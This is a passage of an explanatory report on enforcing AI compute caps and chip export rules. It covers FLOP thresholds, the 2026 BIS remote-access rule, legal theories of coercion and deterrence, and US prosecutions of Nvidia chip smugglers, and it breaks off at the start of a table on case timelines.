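# Enforcing compute caps and chip export rules against developers who resist or relocate

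## Compute caps, chip export rules and what enforcing them requires

Compute caps and chip export rules are two ways for a government to restrict artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, and also the machines that do it. A compute cap forbids training above a stated amount of compute. Chip export rules require a government licence to export listed advanced AI chips to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The United States has controlled exports of such chips to China since 2022. Compute caps are still proposals, and the most ambitious would apply worldwide.

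Compute caps and chip export rules are both hard to enforce because some developers and suppliers will hide what they are doing, refuse to comply, or move to places where the rules do not apply. People disagree about whether a regulator can deal with all of them without armed force behind it.

### Why the rules attach to chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model and send it anywhere at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to hand over. Chips can also be counted, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, usually in a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

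Their last reason is that few firms make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's designs. Its most advanced work depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are sold only by the Dutch firm ASML. A government with influence over those three companies can attach conditions to most of the world's advanced AI chips before their first sale. The rest of the supply chain is much less concentrated, so the leverage comes from these few steps in the middle. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) lists metals from seven countries on several continents, and wafers and gases from China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

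Control over chips also weakens after they are sold. A cluster of ten thousand chips is easy to detect, but a crate of servers looks like any other freight, and its owner can resell it. Sastry and colleagues themselves list diversion and evasion as limits of the approach, along with "decoupling", in which the restricted country builds its own supply chain. They add that better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and that some dangerous specialised systems never needed much. A fixed compute limit therefore becomes looser over time unless the regulator revises it.

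### Thresholds and caps

The unit for such limits is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number it can perform per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled. The two quantities are easy to confuse (Bernabei and her co-writers give the European Union's limit as a rate per second, when it is a total). The relation between them is simple:

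total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. If developers achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, ten thousand H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and one thousand reach it in about 290. A regulator who has counted the chips therefore knows how much computation their owner could do in a given time, but must also know how the chips were running, and for how long, to determine how much the owner has done.

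A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, without a ban. Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating it as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They identify the first working example as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting line at 10^26 operations and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two thresholds matter in December 2026:

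- The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
- California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and the largest of them must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

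Neither the European nor the Californian law forbids training above its compute threshold, and no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a general cap on training compute. Companies that cross a threshold must provide documents, run tests and accept some delay, in exchange for access to a market they want. A cap would require them to give up the more capable system altogether, so they would be correspondingly more tempted to cheat. Good compliance with the existing laws would therefore be weak evidence that developers would comply with a cap.

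### What the American export rules allow

American export law already works by prohibition, and has given people a strong motive to evade it. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge, required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

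The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export advanced chips to China, which was close to a ban. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and equivalent or less powerful chips, as set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is powerful but no longer a leading chip. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places it two generations behind Nvidia's best and adds that the US government never agreed to sales of the generation in between. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, and may not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. The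 Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The permission covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, a licensed H200 must be shipped to the United States, incur a 25 per cent tariff and pass its test before it can go to China. This route is costly, but it gives American inspectors one chance to check every licensed chip.

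The US government approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. The Chinese government can also block chips that the US has licensed for sale. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland.

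The larger change of 2026 concerns chips that never enter China. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly mention Chinese firms that rent remote access to chips owned by others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to meet that demand. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that by October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access supplied about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. People have reason to conceal both activities, especially smuggling, so the similarity between the two estimates may be a coincidence.

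A BIS rule restricting the rental of advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies from China or the other embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", BIS's own measure of chip power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this limit equals about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would need about thirteen months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. This is the closest the American rules come to a compute cap, but it limits the capacity a customer can rent rather than the size of a training run, and a licence can lift the limit.

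The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule binds anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that BIS treats a switch to a forbidden use as a new transfer that needs its own licence. If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

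The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in these countries, which means sending a controlled item to a forbidden buyer after declaring a permitted one. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties.

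The rental control's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it the missing authority. That bill has passed the House of Representatives (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*) but has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether existing statute supports every part of the rule, so an operator facing a penalty could argue in an American court that the rule exceeds BIS's authority.

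### Who enforces the rules

BIS grants and refuses licences, imposes civil fines, and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence. In 2025 it had only eight export-control officers abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia from Singapore. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds them. The officers often arrange their visits with the data centre in advance. They get access because the owner fears blacklisting and the host government wants to keep American business.

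BIS may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export system, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides for up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. American customs officers can detain and seize unlawful shipments at the US border, but they can't stop a chip travelling from Taiwan to Malaysia to China. Federal agents can arrest a suspect in the United States, but elsewhere they need the local police or an extradition.

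The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, a small sum for the largest developers, who could face very large fines in Europe.

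### Three tasks and four ways of not complying

A regulator enforcing compute caps or chip export rules has to detect violations, compel the violator to stop or pay, and keep the rule effective when the violator moves. It can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, investigators may know exactly who shipped a consignment of chips but have no means of punishing that person if they stay abroad. "Reach" here means the chance that a regulator can carry out a penalty once it has identified the violator.

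Companies can evade export rules by hiding from inspectors where their chips have gone. According to an American indictment, an export-control officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines, which had gone to China.

A firm that refuses to comply does so openly, so the regulator has no trouble detecting it. Enforcement then depends on what the regulator can take away from the firm or do without its help. In 2016, for example, Apple declined to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone and contested the demand in court. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI then hired someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could have forced Apple to help.

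Resisting by force is rarer, and the obvious examples come from outside the technology industry. In 2014, armed supporters of Cliven Bundy, a Nevada rancher who owed years of grazing fees, confronted the federal agents who were impounding his cattle, and the agents released the animals. When people resist this way, the state must use more force, wait, or give up.

Relocating means moving chips, computing work, staff or legal seat to a place where the rule does not apply or nobody enforces it, as Chinese companies did when they rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Unlike the other three, it may break no law. BIS now maintains that large rentals of this kind have been unlawful since 2023, a position that surprised much of the industry.

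The categories describe conduct, so a company can move from one to another as the rules change. Some people in the data-centre business expect the November rule to have this effect. They think smaller operators in Southeast Asia whose only customers are Chinese may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China than to look for new tenants.

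## Whether a rule needs force behind it

Legal philosophers have argued for almost two centuries about whether a rule needs force behind it. If it does, chip export rules and compute caps ultimately depend on armed officers, and a regulator who cannot send them has no rule at all. The case for this view is that a fine deters nobody unless someone can collect it, and a prison sentence has to begin with an arrest.

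### Commands and reasons

The English jurist John Austin published the classic version of the view that law needs a threat behind it in 1832. As *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) summarises his theory, laws are general commands, and a command is a wish backed by a threat from someone willing and able to carry it out. The commands that count as law come from a sovereign, whom most of the community habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody. Austin did not insist that the threatened harm be physical, but many later writers did. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory.

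Weber's definition helps explain why open defiance can worry a government more than fraud does. A smuggler who hides from the police leaves the state's monopoly on force intact, while an armed group that turns them away shows that the state lacks that monopoly in that place on that day.

H.L.A. Hart attacked Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He pointed out that legislators pass laws that bind themselves, though nobody can command himself, and that custom can be law even if no one commanded it. Hart also thought that Austin had misdescribed the people who obey. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had recommended looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Hart answered with the "puzzled man", for whom the rule itself is a reason to act. *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016) describes him as wanting to know what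 the law is in order to know what he should do.

Replying to Hart in *The Force of Law* (2015), Frederick Schauer accepts that law without coercion is possible. But he told the University of Virginia School of Law that law is "predominantly coercive" and that Hart's followers had neglected this for half a century. He compares coercion in law to flight in birds. Some birds cannot fly, but anyone who studied only those would learn little about birds. He also objects that Hart's puzzled man rests on an empirical claim for which Hart offered no evidence.

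The New Rambler Review's *Coercion and the Law* cites Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* as evidence that people obey even where they face no sanction. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, goes further and doubts that fear of penalties is even the typical motive, a notable concession from an economist. But Tyler asked Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, where most people have far less to gain than an AI developer that expects one more training run to put it ahead of every rival.

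Both men's descriptions probably fit some of the people involved in the chip trade. A regulator depends on shipping clerks, compliance lawyers and data-centre managers who will follow a rule once they understand it, and who may report a colleague who does not. It also needs a way to deal with people who understand the rule and still won't follow it.

### Persuasion with sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite designed a strategy for dealing with both kinds of people. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm by explaining the rule and asking for changes. If the firm resists, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

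Most cases should end in persuasion, at the base of the enforcement pyramid, but sanctions are still necessary. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works so often because both sides know the regulator can escalate if it fails. A regulator with a severe sanction in reserve can be polite.

The milder penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the top. If an agency can only punish a company by closing it down, it will rarely dare to do so, and companies will know that. This is a real danger for AI rules because a government may be very reluctant to close a developer that its economy or army relies on. The European Commission is better placed because the AI Act gives it several milder powers to use before it takes a model off the market.

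The pyramid, however, depends on the firm staying in place while the regulator escalates penalties. If a company can move its chips after the first warning letter, gradual escalation just gives it time to relocate.

### Exclusion instead of force

Taking away a licence is a severe penalty but involves no violence. Hathaway and Shapiro build a general theory on penalties like this. They use the term "outcasting" for enforcing a rule by shutting the violator out of the benefits of cooperation. They argue against the view that international law is not really law because it has no police.

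One of their examples is medieval Iceland, which from 930 had a national legislature and courts but no army, police or public prosecutors. The victim of a crime had to sue. If he won a serious case, the court could declare the defendant an outlaw, who lost his property and had to leave the country for three years or for life. This system was less peaceful than the word "outcasting" suggests, because the law left violence to private citizens, and anyone could kill a lifelong outlaw with impunity.

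The Montreal Protocol, a modern treaty that limits substances that damage the ozone layer, is a clearer example. Members may trade certain of those substances only with other members, and a member that breaks the rules can lose its trading rights. Hathaway and Shapiro also discuss President Nixon, who commanded the armed forces, so it is unclear who could have forced him from office. The prospect of impeachment and disgrace was still enough to make him give up the Watergate tapes when the Supreme Court ordered him to.

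Whether exclusion works without force depends on whether those imposing it can carry it out alone. A country can recall its diplomats without any help from the country it is punishing. But if a port forbids an unsafe oil tanker to leave, the crew can sail anyway unless the port seizes the ship. Hathaway and Shapiro, who call this kind of exclusion "outcasting", conclude that it is weaker when it withdraws a permission than when it withholds something the outcasters supply.

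An export rule can work without force because the supplier only has to refuse to sell the chips. The United States relied on this when it cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts in 2018. A cap on what developers may do with chips they already own is harder to enforce. Unless the owner is forced to comply, it can ignore the cap for as long as it has working chips, electricity and staff.

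Even a refusal to sell relies on coercion of the seller. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to sell to anyone who pays, but its executives face prison under American law if they knowingly break the export rules. The US government does not need to reach the foreign buyer because it can reach the seller. A cut-off is therefore only as effective as the government's control over suppliers, and it does not stop a buyer who has another source.

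Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge further limits. Outcasting has little effect on a country that is already isolated, such as Burma, which had few benefits left to lose. It also favours powerful countries. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorised Antigua to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year in a dispute over internet gambling, Antigua did nothing, probably in part because it bought more than half its imports from the United States. Both limits apply to chips. China's effort to replace American technology reduces what a future cut-off could take away, and a supplier country may hesitate to exclude one of its largest customers. Exclusion also fails if nobody knows whom to exclude, and a smuggler whose company is cut off can register another.

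### What treaty compliance shows

Treaties test how far rules can work without force, because no police force has authority over the states that sign them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that governments generally keep their agreements. It argues that officials follow established rules by routine, because recalculating the costs and benefits every time would take too much work, and that a treaty already reflects each government's interests, since each had to consent to it. When a state falls short, the paper argues, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or officials to comply, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed.

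They do not claim to have proved this, and they concede that nobody knows how to measure the overall rate of compliance. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

If they are right, regulators should spend less on punishment and more on clear drafting, technical help and openness about who is doing what. Their explanation fits some of the trouble over chip exports, because data-centre companies that were surprised by how BIS reads its 2023 rule may not have meant to break it.

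Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties but argue that this is weak evidence about enforcement, because governments avoid treaties that they expect someone to break. They illustrate this with a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

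A "deep" treaty requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5 per cent, each country must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that larger cuts need stronger threats does not depend on them very much.

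Some historical evidence supports this argument. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious for an arms agreement, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and was reluctant to respond to those it knew about. In trade, by contrast, governments made retaliation against rule-breakers much more automatic when they created the WTO and agreed to deeper commitments.

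The arms reductions at the end of the Cold War are a problem for Downs and colleagues because those agreements were deep and had little enforcement. They answer that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may have demanded less than they seemed to. That is plausible, but because they set aside the main counterexamples to their argument, they needed more cases than they had.

A compute cap would change what developers do about as much as any AI rule could, so it would probably need much stronger enforcement than today's reporting and testing duties.

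### Gain, detection and reach

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard way to think about how much enforcement is enough. In a 1968 paper, he treated crime as a decision in which the offender compares the gain with the expected punishment. In the simplest version, the expected punishment is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Durlauf and Nagin apply the same calculation to prison sentences.

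"Probability of punishment" hides several steps. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes it as a chain: the chance that the police catch the offender, the chance that a court then convicts, and so on. For a developer who might leave the country it helps to separate detection from reach. Write g for the gain from breaking the rule, p for the chance of detection, c for reach, F for the penalty and m for the cost of moving abroad, which is zero for a developer who stays. Breaking the rule then pays if

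g > p × c × F + m

In this invented example, a developer would gain 100 by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is 0.3, and the penalty is 500. Reach is the chance that the regulator can impose the penalty, which is 1 at home and 0.2 abroad.

| What the developer does | Gain | Expected penalty | Cost of moving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violates at home | 100 | 0.3 × 1 × 500 = 150 | 0 | −50 |
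| Moves and violates | 100 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 500 = 30 | 40 | +30 |
| Moves and violates, with a supply cut-off | 100 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 500 = 30 | 80 | −10 |

The developer would comply if it couldn't move, but moving costs only 40, so it gains 30 by leaving. If the regulator can persuade or compel suppliers to cut off developers who leave, the cost of moving rises to 80 and the developer stays, even though the regulator's own reach abroad hasn't improved.

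To prevent the move without a cut-off, the regulator would have to raise the expected penalty from 30 to 60. It could double the fine to 1,000, double the chance of detection to 0.6, or double its reach to 0.4. If its reach were zero, raising the fine or the chance of detection would have no effect. The same is true if moving is lawful, because then there is no penalty to collect.

Force matters in this model because it increases reach, but extradition treaties, seizable assets and the loss of a valuable market also increase it. Reach falls when a developer at home refuses to comply and is armed, as it does when a developer is far away in another country.

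The model assumes that some penalty is large enough to deter a developer, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer's managers believe that the forbidden system would bring them enormous wealth or power, no fine will deter them, and the regulator must make the violation impossible or stop it partway.

### Why certainty counts for more than severity

Research on crime suggests that very large fines would be a poor substitute for inspectors. Nagin reviewed the evidence and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In the formula, by contrast, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection.

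He relies most on five studies. Two examined whether young people offend less once they are old enough to face the heavier sentences of adult courts. Neither found convincing evidence that they do, although young men in one study did expect a greater risk of jail. A third study found no effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more, did reduce arrests, which were about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one. But the researchers judged that so much imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

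The fifth study was a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. A credible threat of a short spell in jail worked so well that the researchers called it "the miracle of the cells". Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people only if an unpleasant consequence is sure to follow, though it need not be harsh. A regulator that is excellent at detecting violations but cannot reach the violators to penalise them may therefore fail to deter them.

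Tyler (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second, and its severity last. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, agrees but draws on an earlier review by Nagin, so it is not independent evidence.

These findings concern individuals, many of them young and few of them with legal advice. A company can look up the penalties and factor them into its decisions, so severity may matter more to it than to individual offenders. On the other hand, Nagin thinks the certainty of being caught deters people partly because they can lose their reputation and their job from an arrest alone. Executives and engineers have a lot to lose from an arrest if they live somewhere that considers the violation disgraceful. This deterrent will be much weaker at a company whose government applauds it for evading American rules.

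### Whether one armed holdout breaks a rule

Suppose one developer openly refuses to obey a rule and posts armed guards at its data centre, and the police withdraw. Other developers might conclude that the regulator has less power to enforce the rule than they had thought, as ranchers could in 2014 when federal agents gave back Cliven Bundy's cattle. Or they might decide that they lose too much to the holdout by obeying. If enough of them stop obeying for either reason, the rule collapses.

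Many rules survive some violations. Chayes and Chayes observe that average speeds on American interstate highways run perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and that the police seem comfortable with this. They find similar tolerance in arms control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest relevant border, although its missile-defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United States protested for years and linked the matter to future agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. Although the Soviet Union was as heavily armed as any violator could be, it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

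The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a Soviet violation because a single radar did not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence, so the United States still had what it had bargained for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived a more serious challenge when North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, without setting off a wave of withdrawals.

Chayes and Chayes suspect that a treaty may collapse after enough defections, or after one flagrant breach by a major player. In 1989 Japan had a legal right to opt out of a new ban on trading ivory. It was such a large buyer that its absence might have ruined the ban, so the United States and several European countries pressed it hard until it gave way. Japan's position mattered because of how much it could weaken everyone else's reasons for complying. Weapons matter only because they make a holdout harder to remove.

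Chip export rules, like speed limits, can be useful even when some people break them. One smuggled server weakens the rules a little, and if smuggling really provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power, it weakens them a lot. Even then, they can slow Chinese developers down, and stopping the next shipment is worthwhile even if the last one got through.

A rule has to meet a different standard when a single violation could be catastrophic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hundred developers could each train a forbidden system, and that enforcement limits each one's chance of doing so to 1 per cent a year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A 99 per cent compliance rate would be excellent for tax collection but inadequate here. Punishment afterwards would come too late, because the threat of it would already have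 failed to deter the violator. The regulator has to find the violator before the training run ends and be able to stop it. If the violator already has the chips and its own power supply, and refuses to comply, force may be the only means left.

Those who want a global compute cap to prevent the creation of an uncontrollable AI system believe it is a rule of this second kind. Whether they are right depends partly on where the cap is. If a run just over the limit were already dangerous, one armed holdout could defeat the cap's purpose. If the limit were far below the dangerous level, a violator would have to keep going for months to reach that level, and the regulator would have time to cut off its supplies first. American officials in the late 1970s applied a similar test to arms control. They needed to identify significant violations in time to respond effectively, but not to catch every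 violation. However, lowering the cap forbids a larger amount of valuable work and increases what a developer gains by breaking it.

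## American prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

American prosecutors have brought enough cases against chip smugglers to test how well the export rules work on people who conceal what they are doing. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026, counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. Much of the detail comes from indictments that have not been proven to a jury, though a Texas businessman and a contractor for a server maker have pleaded guilty.

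### Chips stopped on American soil

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014 and left it inactive for ten years. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the company bought, or tried to buy, $160.8 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu sent chips to China and Hong Kong through Singapore and Malaysia, with shipping papers that misdescribed them. He had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence.

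Hsu's first consignment left for Singapore in late November 2024. Three months later, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse put false brand labels on Nvidia chips, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment there the next day. Prosecutors treat the New Jersey chips as part of separate schemes, but they allege that the two men charged over those chips had ties to a Hong Kong logistics company that had also sent Hsu money. They named the whole investigation Operation Gatekeeper.

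Agents arrested Hsu that month, and he was convicted in November 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney in Houston called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case and said his office had kept about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth had already reached China. By those figures, the authorities stopped roughly two-thirds of the trade. But Hsu had paid only $53 million in total, so much of what they stopped may have been purchases he had not completed.

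The two men charged over the New Jersey chips, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were in custody in December 2025. Gong faced up to 10 years in prison and Yuan up to 20. A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026, but it is unclear what sentence he received.

Operation Gatekeeper moved quickly for a case of this kind, probably in large part because of geography. The chips were in American warehouses and the main suspect lived in Texas, so agents could conduct surveillance, seize chips and make arrests without asking another government. Hao Global was also an unusual customer, with a vacant office, almost no assets, and more than $50 million received from companies and individuals with links to China.

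### A large customer in Southeast Asia

The biggest case concerns Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, declared itself the final user, and then had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

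Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a firm figure for diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was a Thai company and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

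When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain what had first made them suspicious. But Supermicro's own compliance staff had grown suspicious enough to put shipments on hold and begin audits as Company-1 bought more, according to the account of the indictment in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and of helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

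The compliance team had asked a good question, since a company that buys far more servers than it can house is probably sending them elsewhere. But one of the people the team had to overrule was a founder, board member and senior vice-president. The dummy servers set up for an American official's visit in December 2025 had already deceived Supermicro's auditors in August. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing them for the visit, which gave prosecutors unusually good evidence.

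Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and to obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*; Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was to start on 2 November, but Patel reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang is still at large.

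Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. In its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the government. Singapore is conducting its own investigation, and its home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive.

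### Evidence and suspects abroad

Greg Lui, who owns a small technology company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), he allegedly used false paperwork and third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. He is presumed innocent. The indictment also refers to co-conspirators, whom prosecutors have not publicly identified.

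In one transaction in the indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers for $7.614 million in January 2024 and sent them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that an email to a Malaysian government official later confirmed that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. American agents cannot search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur on their own authority, but a Malaysian official can ask an importer where its goods went, and the answer can become evidence in an American court.

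Foreign prosecutors can also bring cases. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that in September 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports to China of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any named in the Supermicro indictment. Taiwanese investigators had earlier detained four people who worked for Supermicro. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports that in October two were still in custody and two were on bail, and that the authorities had recovered 50 servers that buyers had obtained by deception.

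Taiwan's help matters because the United States has no extradition treaty with it. If Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, is there, American agents cannot simply take him into custody, but Taiwanese prosecutors could put him on trial. Enforcement against smugglers in Taiwan therefore depends heavily on how seriously Taiwan takes the offence, and it seems to take it more seriously than it used to. The United States has almost no power to act against buyers in China, and none of the cases has recovered a server that got there.

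### Years between shipment and sentence

Research on deterrence puts the speed of punishment second only to its likelihood. On that measure the Houston case is an exception.

| Case | Alleged start | First arrest | Time between | First sentence |
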